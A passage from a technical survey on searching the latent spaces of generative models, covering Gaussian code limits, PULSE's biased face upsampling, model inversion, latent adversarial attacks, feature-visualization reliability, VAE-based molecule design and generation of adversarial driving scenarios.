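That is about 360 standard deviations above the typical length, and the Gaussian density there is lower than at a typical draw by a factor of e^65,536. The limit is also slightly too strict. About 0.27% of Gaussian values lie beyond ±3, so clipping would change about 44 coordinates of a typical draw. Tightening the limit to ±1 would reduce the maximum length to 128 but change nearly a third of a typical draw's coordinates.

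Shrinking towards the mean is common in GANs, where it goes by the name of truncation. StyleGAN, a GAN known for its realistic faces, first converts a Gaussian code z with 512 coordinates into a second code w. Truncation replaces w with

w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average of many such codes and ψ is between 0 and 1. A smaller ψ gives more ordinary faces with fewer defects, at the cost of variety. This works because w̄ decodes to a plausible average face. The mean of a Gaussian code is the origin, so shrinking Stable Diffusion's noise by ψ = 0.7 reduces its length from 128 to 90, far below the typical range.

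Repeated shrinking does not set a fixed limit either. If a search takes steps of length s in a constant direction and multiplies the code by ψ after each one, the code's length settles at sψ/(1 − ψ). With ψ = 0.99, this is 99 for steps of length 1 and 495 for steps of length 5, so the final length depends on how steep the objective is.

Projection onto a sphere fixes the length exactly. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, proposed it because a likelihood penalty pulls codes towards the origin. After each step the code becomes

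z ← √d · z / ‖z‖,

where d is the number of coordinates. Its length is then always typical, but its direction is still free. The table applies each limit once to four codes with 16,384 coordinates.

| Code | Length | Clipping to ±3 | Shrinking by 0.7 | Projection to length 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random draw | 128 | Changes about 44 coordinates | Length 90 | Almost no change |
| Every coordinate 3 | 384 | No change | Length 269 | Every coordinate becomes 1 |
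| Every coordinate 1 | 128 | No change | Length 90 | No change |
| One coordinate 128, the rest 0 | 128 | Length 3 | Length 90 | No change |

None of the three limits turns an unusual code into a typical one. Projection turns the second code into the third, a constant vector of the kind that made image models fail in Bodin and colleagues' experiments. Only clipping reduces the single huge coordinate, and the resulting code has length 3.

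### Realistic faces of the wrong people

PULSE enlarges tiny photographs of faces by searching for a StyleGAN code that generates a face which, once shrunk, matches the photograph to within a small tolerance. At its largest scale, it turns a 16 by 16 pixel image into one of 1,024 by 1,024. Each original pixel is replaced by 4,096 new ones, so a great many different faces fit the same input.

PULSE's outputs look realistic. Forty raters gave the smaller ones an average of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for real photographs, and the largest ones scored better than real photographs on an automatic measure of naturalness. But when Menon and colleagues tried PULSE on faces from outside their test set, they noticed a bias towards white faces and looked for its cause.

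They first varied the radius of the sphere, in case the missing faces had codes of unusual length, and found no effect. Running the search from many random starting points made no apparent difference either. They also counted how often PULSE found any matching face, using 100 photographs from each group in a more balanced dataset. The rate was 79.2% for Black faces, 83.4% for white faces and 90.2% for Latino faces. These differences seemed too small to be the main cause.

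Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% Black. Suppose a blurred input fits faces from both groups equally well, and the search returns faces about as often as the generator normally produces them. The search would then return a white face about seven times as often as a Black one. The output would look realistic and match the input, but still show the wrong person. Staying on the generator's manifold therefore does not make a result correct, because any details the objective leaves open depend on the generator's training data.

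Loosening the limits to fix this problem can make the images unrealistic. StyleGAN feeds 18 copies of w into its layers, and PULSE already lets the copies differ slightly. An earlier method let them vary freely, which allowed it to make the face generator reproduce pictures of cats. When Menon and colleagues relaxed the limits further, they mostly got unrealistic faces or images that were not faces.

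### How much of the gradient follows the manifold

Model inversion is activation maximization used as an attack on privacy. The attacker has a classifier trained on private photographs and searches for an image that reveals what one class looks like, such as one person's face. Against large networks, the search works poorly over pixels but well over a generator's codes. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with the chain rule.

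Let g be the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, and J the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code. The gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg, and a small step along it changes the image by a multiple of JJᵀg. This change is a combination of J's columns, which are the directions in which the generator's output can move. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of g perpendicular to all of these columns, so every step filters out the off-manifold part of the gradient. The step also amplifies the directions in which the generator's output changes fastest.

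To measure how much the filter removes, Peng and colleagues define an alignment score

‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖,

where P projects a vector onto the directions open to the generator. A score of 1 means that the gradient lies entirely along the manifold. The gradient (1, 5) in the toy example scores about 0.2. A random vector scores about √(k/d) for a generator with k code coordinates and d pixel values, which is 0.090 for their small face generator and 0.058 for StyleGAN.

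The gradients of ordinary face classifiers scored only slightly higher than random vectors. A score of 0.1 means that 1% of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold, so a search over pixels that follows this gradient moves almost entirely in off-manifold directions. The scores stayed low throughout the search even as the classifier's confidence rose, so rising confidence doesn't show that a search is moving in realistic directions. The scores are probably somewhat too low, because the measurement counts real variation in faces as off-manifold if the generator cannot produce it.

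Peng and colleagues also trained classifiers to have better-aligned gradients, expecting them to be easier to attack. The evidence for this is modest. As the alignment score on training images rose from 0.175 to 0.339, the attack's success rate rose from 77.92% to 80.76%. When the alignment score reached 0.406, the success rate fell to 69.72%, but by then the classifier had also become less accurate.

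Averaging the gradient over 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the image, a technique related to jitter, was simpler and had a larger effect. It raised success against one classifier from 81.51% to 93.76%. It also raised alignment, but the generator discards the off-manifold part of the gradient anyway, so the gain in success must come from a better direction within the manifold, which the alignment score does not measure.

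### Artifacts inside the latent space

A search can also go wrong while staying within the generator's range of outputs. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encode a photograph with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, then adjust the code until a classifier mislabels the decoded image. They softly penalize pixel changes beyond a fixed size. They do not clip the code, because limits on its coordinates do not translate into a clear limit on the pixels.

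The decoder tends to produce smooth changes, but over many steps the search built up small local artifacts in the code. Shaar and colleagues measured the damage with FID, a distance between the statistics of two sets of images, where lower is better. Encoding and decoding photographs without any search gave an FID of 34.6. The basic search, without the pixel penalty, raised it to 122.1. Blurring the change to the code every ten steps lowered it to 85.0, but also lowered the attack's average success rate against a range of classifiers from 96.8% to 82.0%. Longer searches raised both the success rate and the FID.

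Eight people then judged whether images from the complete method were original or modified. They judged 19.0% of these images to be original, compared with 91.5% of untouched photographs and 19.2% of images from one of the pixel attacks. In this small test, images from the latent search were about as easy to spot as those from an ordinary pixel attack. One likely reason is that this autoencoder's code is a grid in which each position mainly controls one patch of the image, like the convolutional codes that produced repeated fragments in Nguyen and colleagues' images. The decoder can therefore produce plausible patches that don't form a plausible picture.

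### Whether optimized images describe ordinary behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, object that even a clear visualization may reveal little about how a network handles photographs. They first showed that a network's owner can fake the images. They added a small circuit to a classifier, with a detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced by a visualization search. An altered neuron still responds to feathers in photographs, but during a visualization the circuit switches to a different signal, and the search produces an image of a doughnut. Altering every output neuron this way reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which adds units that are inactive on all natural images, gave 512 units in one layer nearly identical visualizations without changing accuracy.

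Few networks contain such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified one. They compared the activations caused by a class's visualization with those caused by photographs of the same class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a cat visualization were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for flower or pizza photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualization apparently excites the right output neuron through different processing than photographs do.

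The third argument is mathematical. Activation maximization finds the input where a function is highest, which gives little information about the function's values elsewhere. Two neurons can reach the same maximum and minimum on the same two images, while one responds strongly to dogs and the other hardly at all. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for general neural networks, knowing both extremes does not guarantee even a correct guess about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

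*Feature Visualization* had already answered part of this objection by treating an optimized image as a hypothesis to check. One neuron's image suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. A search for several images at once, which rewarded differences between them, produced some without eyes, suggesting that the neuron responded to fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture. The article also acknowledges that weak limits on the search give images with little connection to real use, while strong limits, such as generators, risk introducing misleading correlations.

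The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that visualizations usually mislead. Nguyen and colleagues' test with altered photographs suggests that visualizations can reflect what a neuron has learned. The comparison of activations is harder to dismiss, though it covered only the output neurons of one network and the standard method without a generator. Both tricks depend on the search leaving the manifold, because the first detects synthetic images and the second uses activations well above those of any photograph. A search that stayed among realistic images with ordinary activations would probably be harder to manipulate.

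Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful for exploration, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis or audit a network that someone else trained. They recommend always looking at real photographs too, but warn that a network's owner can manipulate which photographs activate a neuron most.

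## Molecule design in the latent space of a variational autoencoder

Software can partly check whether an optimized molecule is realistic, whereas judging an optimized image usually takes a person. Chemists often write a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text in which ethanol is CCO and benzene is c1ccccc1. A string is invalid if a ring or bracket never closes, or if an atom has more bonds than it can form, and programs such as RDKit detect these faults. Researchers can therefore count how often a latent search ends in an invalid string.

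### The search loop

Chemists have made about 10⁸ substances, while estimates of the number of possible drug-like molecules range from 10²³ to 10⁶⁰, too many to test. Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016) introduced molecule design in the latent space of a VAE in *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*. They trained a VAE on 250,000 drug-like molecules. Its encoder turns a SMILES string into a code of 196 numbers. Its decoder samples a string from the code one character at a time, so the same code can produce different molecules.

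The search over codes uses Bayesian optimization, a method for objectives that are expensive to evaluate, such as a laboratory test. Most of the work falls to a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of any code and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The standard loop has four steps:

1. Encode a set of molecules whose scores are known.
2. Fit the surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, to the pairs of codes and scores.
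3. Use the surrogate to choose the next code to try.
4. Decode that code, score the molecule, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

A common rule for step 3 is to pick the code z with the largest expected improvement,

EI(z) = E[max(0, f(z) − η)],

where f(z) is the uncertain score and η is the best score so far. Codes that would probably score below η can still rank highly if there is some chance that they score far above it.

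Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues fitted their surrogate to 2,000 molecules and maximized 5 × QED − SAS, where QED estimates how drug-like a molecule is and SAS estimates how hard it is to make. They started from molecules that scored in the bottom tenth. Searching the latent space consistently ended at better molecules than a random search or a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines existing molecules.

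### Why the search reaches dead regions

Between 70% and less than 1% of the decoder's strings were valid molecules, depending on the size of the molecules and the density of the training data. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues attributed the invalid strings to "dead areas" of the latent space. They used a VAE instead of a plain autoencoder to shrink these areas, but some remained. When they decoded 5,000 random codes up to 1,000 times each, about a quarter of the codes never produced a valid molecule.

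Bayesian optimization tends to favor such areas. Suppose the best score so far is 3. Near known molecules, the surrogate predicts 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an expected improvement of 0.008. Far from its data, a Gaussian process predicts roughly the average score with high uncertainty, say 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The predicted score is lower, but the expected improvement is 0.227, about 27 times as large. Favoring uncertain points is sensible when every candidate is a real object, because testing one is informative. But the surrogate has no information about where the decoder works.

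Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Constrained Bayesian optimization for automatic chemical design using variational autoencoders*, tested this explanation. They added about 1%, 10% or 50% noise to the values of training molecules' codes and decoded each code 500 times, with 50 codes in each group. Validity fell as the codes moved away from the training data, and it was lowest for codes chosen by Bayesian optimization. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato infer that those codes lay furthest from the data, which is plausible, although the test measured validity, not distance.

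Far from the data, the decoder also often produced methane. In SMILES, methane is the single letter C, by far the most common character, so a decoder may well output just one C for a latent code it has learned little about. Methane passes every validity check but is useless as a drug, so Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato also counted "realistic" molecules, meaning valid ones with strings longer than five characters.

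### Bounding the box

The simplest remedy is to clip every coordinate to between −b and b. A small b may exclude the best molecules, but even with b = 5, a point drawn uniformly from the box is about 2.9 times as far from the origin as a typical draw from the prior, whatever the number of dimensions. With b = 15, it is about 8.7 times as far.

Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal measured the effect on a SMILES autoencoder in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (2021). Their objective was penalized log P, a common benchmark. Log P is the logarithm of the ratio of a compound's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, to its concentration in water, and the penalties are for difficult synthesis and large rings. 22% of the decoded strings were valid with b = 5, but only 1% were with b = 10 or 15.

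### Learning which codes are valid

Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato trained a classifier to predict whether a code decodes properly. They labelled a code positive if more than 20% of its decoding attempts gave realistic molecules. The positive examples came from training molecules and the negative ones from random points in the box, with 117,440 of each. The search then maximizes

EI(z) × Pr(z is valid).

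In the example above, suppose the classifier gives the nearby code a 95% chance of being valid and the distant one a 2% chance. Their values become 0.0079 and 0.0045, so the nearby code now ranks first. If no code reaches a set probability of being valid, the search ignores the objective and looks only for valid codes.

Over five runs, the constraint raised validity from 12–51% to 86–97%. The share of codes that gave realistic molecules rose from less than 5% to more than 80%. The average new molecule moved from the 36th to the 92nd percentile of the training data on penalized log P. But many of the extra molecules were repeats, and the constrained search found only slightly more distinct new ones. The classifier probably learned mainly to distinguish the neighbourhood of the training data from the rest of the box. If so, it would also reject workable codes outside that neighbourhood.

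### Avoiding codes where the decoder is uncertain

Notin and colleagues' filter needs no labelled examples of valid and invalid codes. They make many slightly different versions of the decoder by randomly switching off some of its units, and then measure how much the versions disagree about a code:

M(z) = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of each version's prediction.

Suppose the decoder outputs a single character, and one of its two versions gives C a probability of 1 while the other gives N a probability of 1. The averaged prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each version alone has an entropy of 0, so M is 1 bit. If both versions give C and N equal probability, M is 0. The second case is ordinary variety, as when two similar molecules share a code. The first suggests that training did not determine what the code should decode to. There are too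 many possible strings to compute M exactly, so Notin and colleagues estimate it from strings that the decoder is likely to produce.

The search then discards any code whose M exceeds a threshold taken from the training data, such as the 99th percentile. For comparison, another filter discards codes with low density under the Gaussian prior. The table gives the share of valid strings and the best penalized log P.

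| Limit on each coordinate | No filter | Prior filter | Decoder-uncertainty filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 22%, best 4.0 | 30%, best 4.2 | 33%, best 4.5 |
| ±10 | 1%, best 3.9 | 3%, best 2.9 | 11%, best 6.6 |
| ±15 | 1%, best 10.3 | 1%, best 3.9 | 5%, best 27.6 |

In the smallest box, the two filters do about equally well. In the larger boxes, the uncertainty filter is clearly better, though most strings are still invalid. In a separate search for arithmetic formulas, 77% of the results were valid with no filter, 76% with the prior filter and 98% with the uncertainty filter. The prior's density is therefore a poor substitute for information about the decoder.

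### Retraining the autoencoder during the search

In *Local Latent Space Bayesian Optimization over Structured Inputs*, Maus, Moore and colleagues (2022) change the latent space during the search, whereas the methods so far leave it as it is and avoid its bad parts. They search only a small box around the best code so far, doubling the box after a run of successes and halving it after a run of failures. This works only if a small change to the code makes a small change to the score, which ordinary VAE training doesn't guarantee. So after ten failures in a row, they retrain the encoder, decoder and surrogate together, which pushes molecules with similar scores closer together. They then re-encode all the molecules found so far, because retraining moves their codes.

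They also replaced SMILES with SELFIES, a notation in which nearly every string is a valid molecule. This removes dead regions in the original sense, because even a meaningless latent code decodes to some molecule.

One task scores molecules by how tightly they are predicted to bind to a dopamine receptor, with lower scores being better. The search reached −13.1 after 100 evaluations, while a genetic algorithm working directly on molecules needed about 1,000 to do as well. After 5,000 evaluations, however, the genetic algorithm had reached −16.5 and the search −15.4. The small moving box accounted for part of the search's gain, and on three other tasks it worked well even without retraining.

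### Objections to searching the latent space at all

Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, argue that these remedies patch a flawed design. (COWBOYS is the name of their method, short for "Categorical Optimisation With Belief Of underlYing Structure".)

The first objection is to fitting the surrogate to latent codes. A VAE learns to reconstruct molecules and can give similar molecules distant codes, so the score may vary erratically over the latent space even if it varies smoothly from one molecule to the next. One code can also decode to several molecules with different scores, and the surrogate can treat those differences only as noise. Retraining a large network on the few scores a search collects risks overfitting.

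They also object that no box can isolate the thin shell where draws from the prior fall. In one VAE with 128 dimensions, the encoder placed 95% of a sample of 5,000 training molecules within a shell 0.06 thick. The prior spreads 95% of its draws over a shell about 2.8 thick, so the training codes filled only a small part of even the prior's typical region.

COWBOYS fits the surrogate to the molecules themselves. It describes each one by a list m that counts small structural features, and measures the similarity of two molecules as

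m·m′ / (‖m‖² + ‖m′‖² − m·m′),

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for molecules with no feature in common. The VAE only proposes candidates. In principle, a user could decode many random draws from the prior and keep those that the surrogate expects to beat the best score so far, f*. Such draws soon become rare, so COWBOYS samples codes with probability proportional to

Pr(f(h(z)) > f*) × p(z),

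where h(z) is the most likely molecule for code z and p is the prior.

The logarithm of this product is an objective plus log p(z), the same form as a likelihood penalty. Maximizing it would pull codes towards the origin, as such a penalty does, but sampling from it keeps them near the shell. The sampler moves by

z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and β sets the size of the step. If ‖z‖² is d, the average of ‖z′‖² is (1 − β²)d + β²d, which is again d. Each proposal therefore stays close to the shell without any projection.

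Moss and colleagues tested COWBOYS with small evaluation budgets, as in real laboratory work. On six design tasks with 100 rounds of five evaluations, it improved faster than the existing latent-space methods, though one of them sometimes matched it. Unlike COWBOYS, several of those methods retrain their VAE. On a second set of 25 tasks with 300 evaluations each, COWBOYS had the highest average score on 19, though many of the margins were within the variation between runs.

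The evidence is stronger for the first objection than for the second. When Moss and colleagues kept the sampler but moved the surrogate back into the latent space, most of the advantage disappeared. On a task named after the enzyme GSK3β, for example, the score fell from 0.41 to 0.29, about the same as the 0.30 of a standard method that searches in boxes. Much of the benefit seems to come from the better surrogate, not from staying in the shell. The method also cannot yet handle searches with tens of thousands of evaluations, because its Gaussian process becomes too slow.

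### Dark areas in newer autoencoders

Recent autoencoders reconstruct known molecules very well. In *LTVAE*, Mondol, Wei and Lobaton (2026) report that 99.30% of reconstructions are valid strings. However, in *Learning a chemistry-aware latent space for molecular encoding and generation*, Talibart and Gilis (2026) still list whole regions of latent space that do not decode to valid molecules as a limitation of existing methods.

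*Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) examines the same problem in systems where a diffusion model generates the codes and a decoder turns them into three-dimensional molecules. It defines dark areas as codes that the diffusion model can reach but that decode to broken or chemically impossible molecules. To address them, it proposes a redesigned autoencoder called TopVAE. Its decoder first predicts which atoms are bonded, and if the result is in separate pieces, it adds the most probable missing bonds until everything is connected. During training, a second procedure assigns bond types within each atom's bonding limits, and the decoder learns from these corrections when they bring its output closer to the true molecule. Switching this second procedure off after training has almost no effect on the results.

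To compare decoders, the researchers encoded 2,000 small molecules and added noise to the codes, up to half their natural spread. Across all noise levels, 90.5% of TopVAE's outputs were valid and connected, compared with 44.4% and 32.6% for two other autoencoders. The other two failed quickly as noise increased. At the highest noise level, under a stricter test that also checks the bonds of every atom, TopVAE scored 66.2% and the others scored 2.3% and 0%.

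Noise of that size makes a code only about 12% longer, assuming that the codes are centred on the origin. The noisy codes are therefore almost ordinary in length, yet two of the three decoders nearly always failed on them. This means a simple Gaussian does not describe where a decoder works. Decoders fail on some codes within its typical region, and Notin and colleagues' larger boxes show that some codes far outside it still decode properly.

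Part of TopVAE's advantage comes from its decoder, which automatically joins loose pieces whether or not the latent code contained a sensible molecule. On larger, drug-sized molecules, only 3.3% of its outputs passed the stricter test at the highest noise level.

### Valid molecules that exploit the score

A valid molecule obeys the rules of bonding but may still be unstable or impractical to make. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues noticed that their decoder sometimes produced such molecules, including ones containing cyclobutadiene, a strained ring of four carbon atoms. In Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato's experiment, only 35.7% of the new molecules from the constrained search passed a set of filters that drug companies and others use to reject troublesome structures, though this was higher than the original method's 6.6%.

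Notin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on penalized log P with the Junction Tree VAE, whose decoder assembles molecules from known fragments and always produces valid ones. The best score was 23.7, but only 1% of the top molecules passed a set of quality filters. With the prior filter, 82% passed, but the best of them scored 3.0. With the uncertainty filter, 89% passed and the best scored 7.7. Here the prior kept the search among sensible molecules, but it also excluded better ones that the decoder could handle.

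Maus and colleagues' stronger search reached an average best score of 545 on the same benchmark, where the previous record for latent-space Bayesian optimization was about 26. A log P of 500 would mean 10⁵⁰⁰ molecules in the octanol for every one in the water, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maus and colleagues acknowledge that these formally valid molecules "clearly abandon any notion of reality", and take the result as evidence that a strong optimizer can exploit the objective. The usual software estimates log P by adding a contribution for each atom, so the search could probably raise the score without limit by adding more atoms with positive contributions.

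Bayesian optimization cannot correct the scoring program's mistakes. If the surrogate overrates a molecule, step 4 of the loop gives the program's score and the next surrogate is more accurate. But the program's own mistakes enter the data as if they were correct scores. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato point out that maximizing log P is the wrong goal, since a drug needs a value within a moderate range. COWBOYS, which keeps its codes close to the prior, reached only 10.7 on a plain log P task where a rival reached 19.5. This is weak evidence against COWBOYS, given the kind of molecules that tend to score highly on this benchmark.

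## Traffic scenarios that make a driving planner crash

A planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides how the car moves, based on the road and nearby vehicles. Recorded traffic contains too few crashes to test a planner thoroughly, so researchers search for crashes in simulation. Crashes are easy to cause if the other drivers can do anything, since an oncoming car can always swerve into the planner's lane at the last moment. A crash therefore counts as the planner's failure only if the other vehicles moved plausibly and the planner could have avoided them.

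*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces STRIVE, a search built around both conditions. It takes eight seconds of recorded traffic, keeps the first two, and changes how the other vehicles move during the remaining six until one of them hits the planner's car. The planner receives the exact position of every vehicle, so faulty sensors cannot cause the collision.

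### A generator of traffic

STRIVE's generator is a conditional VAE trained on nuScenes, a set of traffic recordings from Boston and Singapore. The molecule VAEs had one fixed Gaussian prior, whereas a conditional VAE's prior depends on the situation. A network takes the map and the first two seconds of traffic and outputs a separate Gaussian for each vehicle over a 32-number code, so a car approaching a junction has different likely codes from a car in a queue.

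The decoder turns all the codes into movement together, half a second at a time, so that vehicles can react to each other. At each step it outputs every vehicle's acceleration and change in turning rate. A bicycle model, a set of equations that treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel, converts these into the next position, heading and speed. This keeps each vehicle's motion physically reasonable even when its code is far from the training data. Removing the bicycle model made predictions of real traffic slightly more accurate, but Rempe and colleagues kept it because the search reaches codes far from that data. The equations don't enforce sensible driving, so a car that obeys them can still turn into oncoming traffic.

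### A stand-in for the planner

To follow a gradient, the search has to know how a small change in another car's code affects its distance from the planner's car. Many planners are programs that provide no gradients. STRIVE therefore gives the planner's car a latent code as well, and repeats four steps:

1. Decode all the codes, which gives a trajectory for every vehicle and a predicted one for the planner's car.
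2. Run the real planner among the other vehicles.
3. Adjust the planner's code so that the predicted trajectory moves closer to the real one.
4. Adjust the other vehicles' codes to bring one of them closer to the predicted trajectory.

For a planner that follows hand-written rules, the final prediction was off by 1.23 metres on average, about a third of a car's length. STRIVE took six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles. Estimating gradients by running the planner many more times was about 40 times slower and took hours per scene.

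### The four loss terms

The search minimizes the sum of a collision term, a prior term, an initialization term and a term for unwanted collisions. The collision term is

Σ δ_it · d_it², with δ_it = exp(−d_it) / Σ exp(−d),

where d_it is the distance between vehicle i and the planner's car at time t, and the sums run over all vehicles and times. The weights δ add up to 1 and concentrate on the closest approach. Suppose that only one moment matters and two cars are 3 and 8 metres away. Their weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the search moves almost only the nearer car. Nobody has to choose the attacker in advance.

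STRIVE sets δ to zero for vehicles behind the planner's car, because the driver behind usually causes a rear-end crash. In some searches, a car then braked sharply in front of the planner's car, which braked too, and a third vehicle hit it from behind. Rempe and colleagues added a penalty against such crashes.

The prior term is the negative log density of each vehicle's code under its Gaussian, so it penalizes unlikely codes. The initialization term penalizes the squared distance between each code and the code of the recorded scene, which is known to be realistic. The last term penalizes the other vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the drivable area.

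### Relaxing the prior for the attacker

The training data contain no crashes, so a strong prior penalizes the very event that the search is looking for. Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to produce crashes with a large prior term. Their solution gives each vehicle its own weight,

w_i = γ_i · 1 + (1 − γ_i) · 0.005,

where γ_i is 1 minus the sum of vehicle i's δ over time. In the two-car example, the nearer car's weight is about 0.012 and the other car's is 0.993. The likely attacker is almost free of the prior, while the surrounding traffic has to stay ordinary. The weights change during the search if another vehicle comes closer. A similar rule lowers the initialization weight from 0.5 to 0.05.

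The relaxation raised the crash rate less than one would expect from this reasoning. Without the initialization term, 34.6% of searches ended in a crash with the relaxed prior, compared with 30.5% when the prior had the same weight for every vehicle. But the relaxation gave the attackers' codes a much lower density. On 33 scenes where every version of the search caused a crash, the attacker's negative log density averaged 579.2 with the relaxed prior and 89.2 with the uniform one.

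For a given vehicle, this quantity is a constant plus half the squared distance of the code from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the same vehicle attacks in both searches, a difference of 490 in this quantity means a difference of 980 in squared distance. The relaxed attacker's code is then at least 31 standard deviations from the mean, far beyond the distance of about 5.7 for a typical draw in 32 dimensions.

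Yet the trajectories were similar. Average acceleration was 1.19 m/s² with the relaxed prior and 1.13 with the uniform one, and the distance to the nearest recorded trajectory was 0.83 and 0.76 metres. The bicycle model and the collision penalties probably keep much of the motion plausible even without the prior. The prior is also too narrow in places. STRIVE has difficulty producing a parked car that pulls out, a realistic hazard, because the training data contain few examples. A uniform prior seems better for finding crashes in typical traffic, and the relaxed one for finding unusual driving.

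### Checking that the planner could have avoided the crash

After a crash, STRIVE runs a second optimization that holds the other vehicles to their trajectories and adjusts the code of the planner's car to search for a likely trajectory that hits nothing. If it finds none, STRIVE discards the scene. This removes cases such as several cars squeezing the planner's car from all sides.

To test the check, Rempe and colleagues ran the rule-based planner with many different settings. On average, the planner avoided the crash with 29.8% of the settings in scenes that passed the check, compared with 11.8% in scenes that failed it. The check therefore selects scenes where the crash is easier to avoid, but it also discards some where the planner could have avoided it.

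The check can also be too permissive, because the second optimization has access to the whole future. In one scene, the "solution" was to stay out of a roundabout, although no danger was apparent at that point. Passing the check shows only that a safe trajectory existed, and a careful driver might not have taken it.

### How many crashes STRIVE found

Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 recorded scenes and kept the 496 in which a crash seemed feasible. The rule-based planner crashed in 1.2% of the unmodified scenes and 27.4% of the optimized ones. Of the new crashes, 86.8% passed the check, leaving about 118 usable crashes. A planner that replayed the recorded trajectory without reacting to anything crashed in 43.7% of cases.

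For comparison, they searched directly over one car's accelerations, using the bicycle model but no learned traffic model. The table covers 139 scenes in which both methods made the replayed car crash.

| Measure | Direct search | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Attacker leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to nearest recorded trajectory (m) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
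| Attacker's negative log density | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Crash passes the avoidability check | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The last two rows somewhat favour STRIVE because its own traffic model computes both. The first three do not depend on that model, and they also show more ordinary driving. The attackers' off-road rate is 10.8%, but 10.6% of ordinary trajectories drawn from the traffic model also leave the drivable area, so most of this fault seems to come from the generator rather than the search.

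### Using the crashes to improve a planner

Rempe and colleagues then tried 432 combinations of settings for the rule-based planner, such as its top speed and the collision risk it accepts. The results below are for scenes they held back from tuning, and include only crashes that at least one combination could avoid.

| Tuning | Crashes in regular scenes | Crashes in generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
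| Regular scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Regular and generated scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for dangerous situations | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Adding the generated scenes made the planner safer in those scenes but worse in regular traffic. The third version avoids this trade-off with a classifier that monitors the last two seconds of traffic and switches the planner to a second group of settings when a crash seems likely.

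No settings helped in most of the head-on crashes and crashes from behind, because this planner cannot change lanes. This is a real flaw, and the search repeatedly produced crashes that exposed it. But the crashes are only modest evidence that the method can reveal unknown flaws, because the researchers built the planner and already knew it could not change lanes.

Recent work on learned planners gives stronger evidence that generated crashes are useful for training. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that training on scenes aimed at a particular planner lowered SparseDrive's crash rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2% in a separate simulated test. Adversarial scenes aimed at no particular planner lowered SparseDrive's rate to 19.1% but not DiffusionDrive's, which was 38.8%. The benefit also varies between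 planners in *CriticalScenes* (2026), where training on generated scenes reduced SparseDrive's crash rate from 52.7% to 28.2% but UniAD's only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

### Guided diffusion models

Most recent generators replace STRIVE's search with diffusion guidance, which pushes each denoising step towards a collision. *CrashDiffuser* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest in a direct comparison. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, first proposes how the attacker should change speed and turn. The diffusion model then generates 20 guided trajectories. The attacker spends one second following the trajectory closest to a collision, and then the process repeats. The table gives results on 208 scenes in which the attacked car follows a simple reactive driving rule. Lower is better in the last three columns, and the last two measure differences from real driving.

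| Generator | Crashes in one attempt | Off-road | Acceleration and jerk | Path shape (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 44.7% | 4.9% | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| SAFE-SIM (diffusion) | 14.1% | 4.1% | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| DiffScene (diffusion) | 16.1% | 41.1% | 0.99 | 3.99 |
| CrashDiffuser | 50.3% | 6.1% | 1.21 | 0.96 |

CrashDiffuser caused a crash in 68.0% of scenes when given three attempts at each. Its paths look the most realistic, but its accelerations look the least realistic, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between causing crashes and smooth motion. They trained the model on 441 simulated crashes, so it avoids STRIVE's problem with a crash-free prior. But an earlier adversarial search produced those crashes, so resembling them is weaker evidence of realism than resembling recorded traffic.

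Stronger guidance does not always cause more crashes. In *LD-Scene* (2025), a diffusion model over STRIVE-like latent codes produced crashes in 1.26% of scenes without guidance, 40.75% with medium guidance and 39.33% with strong guidance. Moving from medium to strong guidance made the scenes more varied but also raised the attacker's accelerations and off-road rate. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) attributes such jitter and off-road driving to errors that build up over many guided denoising steps, and applies the guidance to the finished actions instead.

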